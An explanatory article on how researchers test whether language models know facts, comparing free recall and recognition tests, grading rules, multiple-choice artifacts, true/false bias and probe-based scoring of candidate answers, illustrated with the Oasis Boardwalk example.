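# Recognition and free recall as tests of whether a language model knows a fact

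## Two ways to test whether a model knows a fact

Researchers have two broad methods for testing whether a language model knows a particular fact. In a free recall test, they ask a question without showing any candidate answers and look at what the model produces. In a recognition test, they show the right answer, alone or among wrong ones, and look at whether the model confirms it or picks it out. A model often passes the recognition test and fails the free recall test for the same fact. Anyone describing a model's knowledge boundary, the line between the facts it counts as knowing and the rest, therefore has to say which test they used.

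The rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) opens with a question about this fact, as an example of one that a model may get wrong even though it holds the answer. The open question below comes from that paper, and the other rows put the same fact into three more formats.

| Format | What the model sees | What it has to return |
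|---|---|---|
| Open question | "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" | A name |
| Four options | The same question, followed by Oasis, The Stone Roses, Happy Mondays and The Charlatans | One of the four |
| True/false | "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. True or false?" | "True" |
| Passage completion | An encyclopedia text on the band's early days, cut off just before the name of the club | "Boardwalk" |

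The open question doesn't include the name, so a model that answers "Oasis" either remembered it or guessed well from the clue alone. Open questions are also the format closest to ordinary use, since people rarely supply the answer when they ask a chatbot something.

A correct pick among four options is weaker evidence than a correct answer in free recall. The model has only ranked Oasis above three other bands, which random guessing would do one time in four. The result also depends on the other options. Here, all three bands played at the Boardwalk, which makes them harder distractors (wrong options in a multiple-choice question) than three string quartets would be.

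The true/false question is a case of verification, in which the model judges a single proposed answer. (Calderon and colleagues use "verification" to mean multiple choice.) A model that tends to answer "true" will pass without knowing anything about Oasis, so passing is evidence of knowledge only if the same model also rejects the claim that The Stone Roses made their debut there.

Completing the passage is cued recall, because the model gets strong context but still has to produce the answer. A fact counts as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like that of its training text, as it does when it supplies "Boardwalk". Calderon and colleagues give the model the whole source text up to the missing name. They add a variant that ends in a question, because a chat model may continue the sentence plausibly without stating the fact. Passing either variant is enough for the fact to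 count as encoded. The completion goes from band to club, the opposite direction to the open question. There is no passage version from club to band, because an article about Oasis usually gives the band's name in its title.

Both tests concern parametric knowledge, which is what a model can draw from its parameters, the numbers set during training. To measure it, researchers question the model closed-book, with no search tool and no document that contains the answer. This restriction can change the score considerably. In *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?*, Zheng, Huang and Chang (2023) put 200 questions to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. It got 130 right unaided and 186 right when the prompt included the evidence. The 56 extra correct answers suggest that the model read the evidence competently, but they are little help in judging what its parameters hold.

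### Scoring a free-recall test

At each step, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and chatbot software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, so careful testers ask it several times.

The question must first have exactly one right answer. Several films premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, so a question about "the film" that premiered there has no single answer unless the writer adds the director's name. Calderon and colleagues had a model with web search look for other correct answers to each question, and they dropped the whole fact if it found any.

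They then draw eight replies per question, with an instruction to give the answer and nothing else. A second language model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect, partially correct or "other", a label for refusals and for replies that the grader cannot check. The grade of the question is

g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct replies and i the number of incorrect ones. Partial answers and refusals drop out of the fraction. The model passes the question if g exceeds 0.5, that is, if it is right more often than wrong. On their definition it knows the fact only if it passes four questions, two wordings for each direction.

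Suppose the eight replies to the Boardwalk question are "Oasis" four times, "The Stone Roses" once, "Happy Mondays" once, "a Manchester rock band" once and "I don't know" once. Then c is 4, i is 2, and g is 4/6, or about 0.67, so the model passes. If the researcher had divided by all eight replies, the grade would have been exactly 0.5 and the model would have failed.

The treatment of refusals can change the score much more. If refusals are excluded, a model that says "I don't know" seven times and "Oasis" once scores 1/1. If they count as errors, the same model scores 0.125 and looks ignorant when it may only be cautious. The choice has little effect in the WikiProfile data, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts, because fewer than 5% of replies were refusals or partial answers. Calderon and colleagues, who tested these facts, excluded those with no gradable reply, which removed between 1 and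 4% of them for nearly all models and 10% for the smallest. The choice would matter far more for a model tuned to decline when unsure.

Answers are also hard to grade when they give a different level of detail from the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues asked which profession Kōbō Abe and Agatha Christie shared. The reference answer was "playwright", and they marked "author" as an error because it was too general, though true. "A Manchester rock band" is the same sort of reply to the Boardwalk question. When Calderon and colleagues gave such replies a weight of 0.51, just enough to pass, the share of facts that Gemini-3-Pro knew without first reasoning rose from 72.4% to 74.3%. This small increase comes entirely from the change in grading.

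The grader can also introduce errors. Older tests matched strings. Zheng and colleagues accepted any reply that contained the reference answer, and Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, first reduced words to their base forms so that "guitars" would match "a guitar". This kind of matching also accepts a reply that hedges between two answers, such as "The Stone Roses, or possibly Oasis", if either one is the reference. Model graders handle such cases better but still disagree on some borderline replies. When the reply was "Kasur" and the reference was "Kasur District", a grader built on Gemini-2.5-Pro marked it correct and one built on GPT-5 marked it partial. The two graders agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 replies, though they may share some mistakes.

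Lucky guesses can occur in free recall as well as in multiple choice. A model that has stored nothing about the gig may still connect "famous band" with a Manchester club and say "Oasis". Repeated sampling does not help, since a model with a strong default guess will produce it eight times out of eight. Asking instead where Oasis first played is a better safeguard because the name of a small club is harder to guess. Calderon and colleagues also screened out facts whose answers looked trivial or guessable.

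Zheng and colleagues asked a model which event ended the period in which the Korean painter Chang Ucchin was born, and the model requested more information. When they asked for his date of birth first, it gave 1891, and then correctly answered that he was born under Japanese rule, which ended with the Second World War. They count this as memory restored by a cue. But Japanese rule in Korea began in 1910, so the date that supposedly cued the correct answer contradicts it.

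Many evaluations take a single answer by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text. This is repeatable and takes little compute, but an answer with a probability of 95% looks the same as one only slightly more probable than the alternatives. Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer. If a model gives "Oasis" 45%, "The Stone Roses" 25%, "The Charlatans" 20% and "The Smiths" 10%, greedy decoding starts with "The", because 55% of the probability lies on answers that begin with that word, and ends at "The Stone Roses". Zhao and colleagues measured how firm a greedy answer was by drawing 100 more samples and counting how many matched it.

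Eight samples are far fewer than that. Calderon and colleagues justify the number by resampling their data, which shows that with eight replies per question, the overall share of facts that pass is stable to within half a percentage point. Results for single facts are still noisy. If a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly each time and never refuses, it will still get at least five of eight right, and so pass, about 17% of the time. If the chance is 60%, it will fail about 41% of the time. A list of facts a model "knows" based on this test will therefore classify a fair number of facts near the threshold incorrectly.

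The final step is to repeat the question in other words, and the evidence on how much wording matters looks contradictory. Zhao and colleagues wrote about 100 wordings for each of 41 relations, such as "is the capital of". Even in the most favourable set-up, with four solved examples in the same wording, the model Llama3-8B gave matching answers to two wordings only about 40% of the time. Calderon and colleagues compared a close-to-source wording with a conversational one in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Their models are newer and mostly much larger, and they asked questions where Zhao and colleagues used sentences with a blank. They also compared overall pass rates, which can be equal for two wordings even when the model passes on different facts under each. Their result therefore supports trusting the averages more than it supports asking each question only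 once.

### What memory research had already found

Psychologists encountered the same problem in people long before anyone tested language models. *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) distinguishes the information available in a person's memory from the part that is accessible under given conditions. In an everyday example from Koriat (2000), we can't recall an acquaintance's name, but we remember it later or recognize it immediately among other names.

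To demonstrate the difference, Tulving and Pearlstone played word lists to 929 high-school students in and around Toronto. The words came under category names, such as "bomb" and "cannon" under weapons, but the students had to remember only the words. Afterwards, half of them wrote the words they could recall on blank numbered lines, while the other half got sheets with the category names printed on them. On the 48-word list with one word per category, the students with cues recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. Everyone had heard the words in the same way, so both groups had stored the same amount when the test began, and the gap in recall had to come from a difference in access.

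They also checked for lucky guesses. On a 24-word list where the cues helped least, the cued group wrote down 3.1 more words per person. Going by how often people name those words when they hear the category, guessing would have made only 0.16 of the extra words correct, but the actual gain was 1.7.

They deliberately used cued recall for this rather than recognition. In a recognition test, the person sees the whole item and only has to decide whether it was on the list, which may take less stored information than producing the word. They called comparisons between recognition and recall "only partly relevant" to whether enough is stored to reproduce an item. The same reservation applies to models. A model that picks Oasis from four names has shown that it holds some information favouring Oasis, but perhaps much less than it would need to write the name unprompted. The passage completion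 is closer to the 1966 experiment, because the model has to write the answer itself.

Zheng and colleagues define the two notions for models in similar terms. A model has memorised a fact if some suitable prompt brings it out, and it recalls the fact if the original question does. They traced 6 of GPT-3.5's 46 factual errors to recall and attributed the rest to missing memorisation. But "some suitable prompt" covers every prompt anyone could write, and they tried little more than asking for the underlying fact directly. Not finding a prompt is weak evidence that none exists, so 6 is better read as a minimum. Similarly, passing the passage test of encoding establishes that the fact is there, but a model that fails might have passed with a different passage.

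By the early 1970s, psychologists disagreed about how recall and recognition relate. In 1972, John Anderson and Gordon Bower set out the generate-then-recognise account, in which recall has two stages. The mind first finds candidates by following associations, then checks each one for signs that it is the item it is looking for. Recognition needs only the check, because the experimenter supplies the candidate. This explains why recognition scores are usually higher. At least in its simple form, the account also predicts that people can recognise anything they can recall, because every recalled item has already passed the check.

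The prediction fails. In *When is recall higher than recognition?* (1968), Tulving had sixteen people learn 48 word pairs until they could go through the whole list twice without a mistake. In a recognition test, they failed to identify about 10% of the second words of the pairs. In 1973 Tulving and Donald Thomson described this effect as recognition failure of recallable words. People failed to recognize a word they were shown, then produced it when they saw the cue that had accompanied it during learning. Tulving and Thomson proposed that a cue works if it was part of the setting in which the memory formed. A word's strongest associates may not help recall if they were absent at the time, while a weak associate that was present helps a lot. The word itself also acts as a cue, and sometimes works poorly in a new setting.

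Recognition tests usually detect more of the facts a model knows, but models can recall some facts that they fail to recognize. A researcher therefore cannot infer the result of one test from the other.

These experiments carry over to language models only in part, because the participants were asked about an event, whether a word was on a list they had just studied, while a model given four band names has to say which is true of the Boardwalk. The closest machine version of the psychologists' task is in Orhan (2023), *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, which trained 19 models on 600 new sentences. It then paired each sentence with an unseen one and counted a model as right if the studied sentence was more predictable to it. One exposure was generally enough for near-perfect scores, even when the unseen sentence differed by a single synonym.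 When the models had to complete a sentence from its first half, none came close to perfect after one exposure, and most needed three. This fits the human pattern of easy recognition and harder recall, but the models recognised strings of words, which is different from knowing whether what the words state is true.

Psychologists have also used recognition to measure stored knowledge. In 1965, J. T. Hart studied the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer but cannot recall it. People who could not answer a question predicted whether they would recognise the answer, then tried to pick it from several options. Hart took a correct choice to mean that they had stored the answer. Koriat (1993) later argued that the feeling comes from whatever fragments people retrieve during the search, right or wrong, and not from an inner monitor that inspects memory directly. His argument concerns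 the feeling and does not challenge recognition as a measure of knowledge. But recognition can overstate what people know, since someone who follows baseball closely may pick the right player by elimination without having stored the particular fact.

### The four possible outcomes

Putting one fact through both tests gives four possible results.

| | Recognised | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | The model answers "Oasis" and also picks or confirms it when shown. | The model answers "Oasis" but picks another band, or says "false", when shown the right answer. |
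| **Not recalled** | The model names another band or none, yet picks or confirms Oasis when shown. | The model fails both ways. |

The rows separate known facts from unknown ones if the criterion is free recall, and the columns do if it is recognition. The choice of criterion matters only for facts the model recognises but can't recall (bottom left) and facts it recalls but doesn't recognise (top right). According to the generate-then-recognise account, the top right cell should be empty. A model that fails both tests (bottom right) may still complete the source passage, in which case the fact is encoded but neither question elicited it.

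The cell a fact lands in also depends on how the tests are scored. If the free-recall test takes one greedy answer while the multiple-choice test repeats each question eight times, some facts will land in the bottom-left cell only because the methods differ. Recognition scores also need chance correction, which rescales them so that blind guessing scores 0, before anyone subtracts a recall score from them.

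## What a recognition test measures

Chance correction adjusts for blind guessing, but a model that doesn't know the fact can still pass a recognition test by ruling out the wrong options, leaning towards "true" or the letter A, or picking the option that looks most like an answer. The effect of each depends on the test's format.

### Multiple choice and the correction for guessing

To find which of k lettered options a model chooses, testers can ask for a single letter and take the one to which the model gives the highest probability, or let the model reason in writing and take the letter at the end of its reply. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) used both methods in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*. In a third method, cloze scoring, testers show the model only the question, compute how probable each option is as a continuation, and take the most probable as its choice. The score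 A is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the answer key.

Suppose the model knows the answer to a share p of the questions and guesses evenly among the k options on the rest. Then A = p + (1 − p)/k, and solving for p gives the chance correction:

p = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, p is (0.80 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 73%. If the model does worse than blind guessing, p is negative.

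The formula assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer finds all the options equally plausible, which is often false. If one of the four bands in the Boardwalk question were a string quartet, a model could exclude it from the words "famous band" and "club" alone. It would then be guessing among three options, so the same 80% would be weaker evidence of knowledge.

| Options still plausible | Score from guessing | Share known, if the model scores 80% |
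|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |

The tester cannot tell from the score alone which row applies, and the row usually varies by question. If half the questions have four plausible options and half have two, the share is 68%.

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by ruling out the wrong options, even if it doesn't know the fact being tested. Suppose the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and the model knows where The Stone Roses, Happy Mondays and The Charlatans each played first, but not where Oasis did. If none of the three started at the Boardwalk, the model can pick Oasis every time. The same three facts are nearly useless on the open question, because the model would have to eliminate every other famous band as well. If the tester replaces The Charlatans with a band whose debut the model doesn't know, the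 model has to guess between that band and Oasis, whereas a model that knows where Oasis first played will still choose correctly. Repeating the question with different wrong options is therefore a useful check, although few benchmarks include it.

### True or false

*Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses a typical verification prompt, which gives the model a statement and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The tester records the model's reply or, in some methods, the probability the model assigns to "True", known as P(True).

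Plain accuracy is a poor score for this test. If 90 statements out of 100 are true, a model that always answers "true" gets 90%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of true statements the model accepts and the share of false ones it rejects. The same model then gets 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, which is the same as random guessing.

But balanced accuracy still doesn't show which way a model errs. A model that accepts 95% of true statements and rejects 45% of false ones has a balanced accuracy of 70%, and so does a model that accepts 45% of true statements and rejects 95% of false ones. If half the statements are true, a "true" from the first model is right only 63% of the time, because the model also accepts 55% of false statements. A "true" from the second is right 90% of the time. Testers should report accuracy on true and false statements separately. *Benchmarking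 LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses the lower of the two accuracies as its baseline, because the mean can be high when one is near its ceiling and the other near its floor.

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, but studies have not found a consistent bias towards "yes" in language models. *RBCorr* (2026) tested several model families and found a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-no questions in every model. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing, so models seem to favour the word itself rather than disagreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models were strongly biased towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Testers therefore have to measure the bias of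 the particular model they are testing.

Testers also have to separate a bias towards agreeing from a preference for a position. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) does this by reversing the options. With "true" as option A, two older vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, answered "true" to 74% and 79% of the statements respectively. With "true" as option B, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "true" 98.5% of the time, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B chose A 85% of the time, although A now meant "false". LLaVA-1.5-7B was therefore biased towards the word "true", and LLaVA-NeXT-7B towards the letter A. The statements were about where objects were in pictures, so the percentages are little evidence about stored facts, but the same method can be used in tests of factual knowledge. A tester who always puts "True" first, as in the prompt from *Truth in Contrast*,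 would mistake LLaVA-NeXT-7B's habit of choosing A for a bias towards agreeing.

Verification can also replace multiple choice on the same material. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) presented each option to a model separately and gave credit only if it accepted the right one and rejected all the others. A model that always answers "true" scores zero. With four options, a model that answers "true" at random half the time passes one question in sixteen. The best fixed rate for random guessing is a quarter of the time, which passes only about 11%. Chance is therefore well below the 25% of ordinary multiple choice, and a 1/k correction would be wrong for this format.

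Judging answers one at a time is also harder because it requires more than choosing among options does. A model that could judge any answer correctly could solve every multiple-choice question by checking each option, but a model that always chose the right option might still misjudge answers shown alone, because it may depend on the guarantee that one of the options is right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 models scored much higher when they saw the options together than when they judged them one at a time.

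### Answering without the question

The simplest way to test how much the options reveal is to remove the question. If the model still picks the right option more often than chance, something in the options must be helping it. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reported this for language models that had seen only a few examples of the task. In 11 of 12 cases, the models clearly beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer. The highest score, 58.5%, was on HellaSwag, the only benchmark in that comparison where people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

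To look for the limit, Chandak and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, and tested it on items it had not seen in training. Their benchmarks included TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions). The last column below shows their scores after the chance correction.

| Benchmark | Options | Correct without the question | After chance correction |
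|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |

MMLU-Pro, which is meant to be a harder MMLU, adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, raising the number of options per question from four to ten. This lowers the score from blind guessing, but it also seems to have made the right answer easier to pick out. In one biology question, the right option is a much longer list than any of the other nine. In a chemistry question about a change in entropy, the right option is "0", the only one without a unit.

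These scores show how much a model can learn to extract from the options, but most models extract less in an ordinary test. The same Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro without the question when the researchers only prompted it. Larger models still do well without such training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thousand questions from each of three benchmarks with the question removed. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Letting the models reason first raised their scores significantly in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score differently.

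The models' written reasoning suggests how they chose correct answers from the options alone. One question asked which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw only the options, chose the car engine because it was the only one that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, this method no longer worked. Models more often recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or inferred the missing question than relied on shallow cues like this. On ARC, when a model guessed at the missing question and then chose correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly. Written reasoning does not always show how a model actually reached its answer, so Balepur and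 colleagues ran several checks and treat it as soft evidence.

A model that reconstructs a missing question and answers it is using knowledge, so its whole score without the question shouldn't be dismissed as cheating. *Artifacts or Abduction* recommends using that score as a stricter baseline, but this would subtract some of that knowledge too. If a model scored 80% with the question and 55.7% without it, replacing 1/k with 0.557 would lower the estimated share known from 73% to 55%. The true share is probably between the two.

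For single facts, the problem may be smaller. Nobody could work out from the options "Oasis, The Stone Roses, Happy Mondays, The Charlatans" that the question was about a club. A model could still choose Oasis because it is the most famous name on the list, and it would often be right if the question writer liked famous answers.

Options can also help in combination with the question. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, once with the options shown and once with free-text answers. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Computing a slightly wrong answer and choosing the nearest option explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without. When the models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained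 a good guide to their free-text performance. Much of the material was mathematics, programming and economics, where a model can test each option against the problem. A question about a band's first gig requires no calculation, so the advantage of seeing the options could be quite different for stored facts.

Raman and colleagues report the advantage with a measure that is easy to confuse with the recall-recognition gap. Their exploitation score is

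E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

where F is the free-text accuracy. This is the gap multiplied by (k − 1)/k, so on four options an E of 12 points corresponds to a gap of 16.

They also doubt that harder distractors solve the problem. With the question removed, MMLU-Pro was harder than MMLU for most models to exploit, but easier for two Mistral models. The reasoning models did better on MMLU-Pro than the other models did on MMLU. In the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, however, the leak was larger on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The two results are compatible, since a model trained on thousands of option sets can learn regularities that a model without that training misses. The number of distractors is a poor guide to their quality, and a test writer would do better to give models each set of options without the question and rewrite the sets they solve.

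Preferences for letters and positions add another distortion. *RBCorr* found that models' preferences were fairly even on four-option questions, and more even in larger models and in those tuned to follow instructions. But the preferences have not disappeared. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, on questions with several correct options, mostly about texts supplied with the question. Even the model with the least letter bias, a version of Gemini, was 6.3% less likely than average to find a correct option when it was labelled M. Three models got an average of 35.5% of the questions entirely right when the options were labelled with numbers, but 30.7% when they were labelled with lower-case letters.

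Spreading the right answers evenly over the four letters keeps a preference for one letter from inflating the average score, because a model that always picks A then gets 25%. But that model still passes every question whose answer is A, and those facts count as recognised. To guard against this, the tester can ask each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and require the model to choose correctly in most or all of them.

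### Comparing the formats with human grading

If answer options distort the result so much, testers could drop them and grade free answers instead. This used to be impractical at scale because people had to do the grading. In answer matching, a second model grades each answer against a reference answer, as Calderon and colleagues did for free recall. Chandak and colleagues checked how well answer matching and several other methods reproduce a trustworthy grading of the same free answers.

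They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for chance in the same way as the formula for multiple choice:

π = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of cases in which two gradings agree, and P_e is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an answer correct. Complete agreement gives a score of 1, and chance-level agreement gives a score of 0. A rule-based checker can determine whether answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, are correct. For answers from the model Qwen2.5-7B, agreement with that checker was as follows.

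| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Verification, option by option | 0.43 |
| A large model judging without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Answer matching by a small model | 0.97 |

Two methods can give similar average accuracy and still disagree on many individual questions. The model's accuracy was about 50% under verification and about 52% under answer matching. At these accuracies, a π of 0.43 means that verification agreed with the checker on only about 72% of the questions. On the rest, the model either solved the problem but failed to verify the options, or verified the options but failed to solve the problem. For multiple choice, 85% of the disagreements were questions that the model got right with options and wrong without them.

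No rule-based checker exists for questions with answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 replies from four models on each of two further benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept only questions that had a single answer and made sense without the options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When recent models graded replies by comparing them with the reference answer, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple choice and verification agreed with the human graders much less. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, removing the options lowered accuracy by over 20%. The ranking of some models also changed on both benchmarks.

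Chandak and colleagues conclude that evaluators should move from multiple choice to answer matching. The case for this is strong when the goal is to predict what users will get from an open question. It is weaker as evidence about knowledge, because all these comparisons used the correctness of the free answer as the standard, and a method that grades the free answer was bound to agree with that standard better than a recognition test. A low π shows that recognition and recall give different results, but not which better measures what the model has stored. Answer matching also has limits. The researchers dropped more than half of the questions because they were too vague without their options or had several good answers, and they did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple replies.

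### Recognising the authors of a paper

Distractors matter most when a recognition score is meant to prove that a model has stored something it can't produce. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Dreaming Up Authors*, which tested GPT-4o on who wrote 9,108 scientific papers. The papers span eight fields and 13 bands of citation counts, with up to 100 papers for each combination. The researchers use citation counts as a proxy for how often a paper appears in training data.

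In the free-recall test, GPT-4o saw a paper's title and year and had to list the authors. Its score for each paper was the number of correct names divided by the number of different names across the true list and the model's list. If a paper has four authors and the model names four people, one of them correctly, there are seven different names and the score is 1/7, or about 14%.

In the recognition test, GPT-4o was given the same title and year with four lists of names and had to reply with a single letter. One list was correct, and the other three had the same number of names, drawn at random from authors in the same field. The correct answer was spread almost evenly over the four letters. Zhong and colleagues then repeated the test with two harder kinds of wrong list. In the first, each wrong list was the correct one with one author replaced by someone from the same field. In the second,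 one author other than the first was replaced by someone who had published with the first author. For single-author papers, the wrong answers in the second kind were three of the author's collaborators.

The table shows five of the 13 bands, with all recognition scores corrected for chance.

| Citations | Free recall | Random lists | One name swapped, same field | One name swapped, real collaborator |
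|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 52.8% |
| 17–32 | 3.3% | 92.5% | 89.8% | 65.5% |
| 129–256 | 7.5% | 98.3% | 94.0% | 78.7% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 27.1% | 98.2% | 94.0% | 86.8% |
| 4,097 or more | 64.5% | 100% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

For papers with at most two citations, GPT-4o could name almost no authors, but when the distractors were random it picked the right author list about 84% of the time, or 78.9% after correction for guessing. Zhong and colleagues compare the corrected figure with a chance level of 25%, but the correction already sets chance to 0, so the margin is wider than they state. They take the result as a sign that the failures in free recall "primarily reflect retrieval limitations rather than knowledge absence".

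The random lists only weakly support this reading. Three of the four options are names combined at random, and the fourth is a real group of co-authors. A model could pick the real list without any memory of the paper, because two of the names often publish together, one of them works on the subject in the title, or the names fit a single research group. The two tests also require very different amounts of information, since free recall requires every name, while one familiar name may be enough to choose a list. Giving credit only for a complete author list with no errors makes both scores all-or-nothing, but it widens the gap between them further and does not correct for this difference.

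When each distractor replaced one author with another name from the same field, recognition fell only from 78.9% to 78.2%. This small drop is less reassuring than it seems, because a reader who knows nothing about the paper can often work out the true list by comparing the options. If the true authors are Adams, Brown, Clark and Davis, and the three distractors replace Adams, Brown and Clark respectively, each true name appears in at least three of the four lists. Choosing the most common name in each position then gives the true list. This method fails only when all three distractors replace the same author, which would happen in one case out of sixteen with four authors and a fresh random choice for each distractor. Nothing shows that GPT-4o used this shortcut, and it would have had to do so without writing out any reasoning.

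The collaborator version is the best of the three. Its wrong lists use real colleagues of the first author, so a model can no longer identify the right list just because it is a plausible team. For papers with one or two authors, the model can't find the answer by comparing the lists either, because all the distractors change the same name. Recognition of the least cited papers fell by a third, to 52.8%, which suggests that much of the original score came from recognising plausible teams.

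Even so, 52.8% is far above zero, so GPT-4o must have had some information that favoured the right names. That information could have been an association between a researcher and the topic in the title, rather than the paper's authorship. A researcher's collaborators often work on different things, so a model with such an association can choose well without having stored who wrote the paper. Zhong and colleagues report no run with the title removed, which would have shown how well the model can choose from the lists alone. That run would not have distinguished stored authorship from matching people to topics, because both require the title.

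Their own data also cast doubt on the retrieval explanation, which requires the papers to have been in GPT-4o's training data. They searched two large open collections of training text for each paper's title together with its first author, and found almost none of the papers with few citations. If GPT-4o's training data are similar, the model can't have stored who wrote half of these papers, let alone four-fifths. The comparison is uncertain because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's training data and the search missed entries with different capitalization or punctuation.

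Zhong and colleagues also studied the internal states of two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. From a model's state just before it began its answer, they could predict how often a paper had been cited much better than from the title text alone. This suggests that the models encode how familiar a paper is. It doesn't show that they store the authors' names, since a model could encode that a paper is unfamiliar precisely because it stored nothing about it. Interventions on the internal state weakly support the same interpretation. Pushing the state in one direction made the models fail on papers they otherwise got right, with Qwen3-32B's error rate rising from 10% to 70% on a sample of 50. Pushing it in the opposite direction did not lead the models to name the right authors for papers they had failed on.

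The retrieval explanation is therefore much more convincing for well-known papers. For papers with between 1,025 and 2,048 citations, GPT-4o recognised 86.8% of the author lists even against real collaborators and scored only 27.1% in free recall, and such papers do appear in training text. For papers with at most two citations, 52.8% is better read as an upper limit on the share whose authors the model has stored. Cued recall would be a more direct test. If GPT-4o were given a reference to such a paper that stopped just before the last author's name, and it supplied that name more often than it named the wrong collaborator, there would be good reason to think that it had stored the authorship.

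## Scoring every candidate answer instead of one reply

GPT-4o's two scores on paper authors are hard to compare because one test asked for every name and the other for a single letter. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure producing an answer and recognising it on the same scale. They score a long list of candidate answers to a question in several ways, then check how often each method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

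The list holds correct answers, including different wordings of the same one, and plausible wrong answers of the same type, so a question about a company gets a list of companies. Each correct answer forms a pair with each wrong one, and

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

A perfect ranking has a K of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. A second measure, K*, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for anything less, so its average over many questions is the share of questions ranked perfectly. The full definition also averages K over every wording of the question, but the experiment used one wording to save computing time.

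K avoids two problems of an ordinary true/false test. A bias towards "true" matters little, since raising every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change their order. K also compares only answers to the same question. When testers pool answers to many questions, a score can look good just because it is higher on easy questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports such a case. Early in a model's reasoning, its internal state added little to a simple measure of question difficulty when answers to different questions were compared, but it could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

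### Four ways to score a candidate

The first score is the probability that the model would produce the answer when asked the question. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so this is a product over the n tokens of the answer:

P(a|q) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × …

K computed from this score represents free recall. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that the score also reflects how common an answer is, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model treats the answer as wrong.

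Long answers do badly on this score because every extra token multiplies it by a number below 1. The second score corrects for length by taking the nth root of the first, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. This gives the typical probability per token.

The third score, P(True), is the probability of "True" in a verification prompt and represents recognition. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) developed it at Anthropic in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, where models of up to 52 billion parameters answered questions and then judged their own answers true or false. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually near 50% and did not reliably match how often the answers were right. Adding twenty examples made the match much closer but helped less in separating right answers from wrong ones. The models were also worse at judging their own answers than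 those of smaller models. Gekhman and colleagues ask the same kind of question about every candidate on the list, regardless of its source.

For the fourth score, the researchers train a linear classifier, often called a probe, on the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text. The probe takes the hidden state for a question followed by a candidate answer, computes a weighted sum of its numbers, and converts that sum into a probability that the answer is correct.

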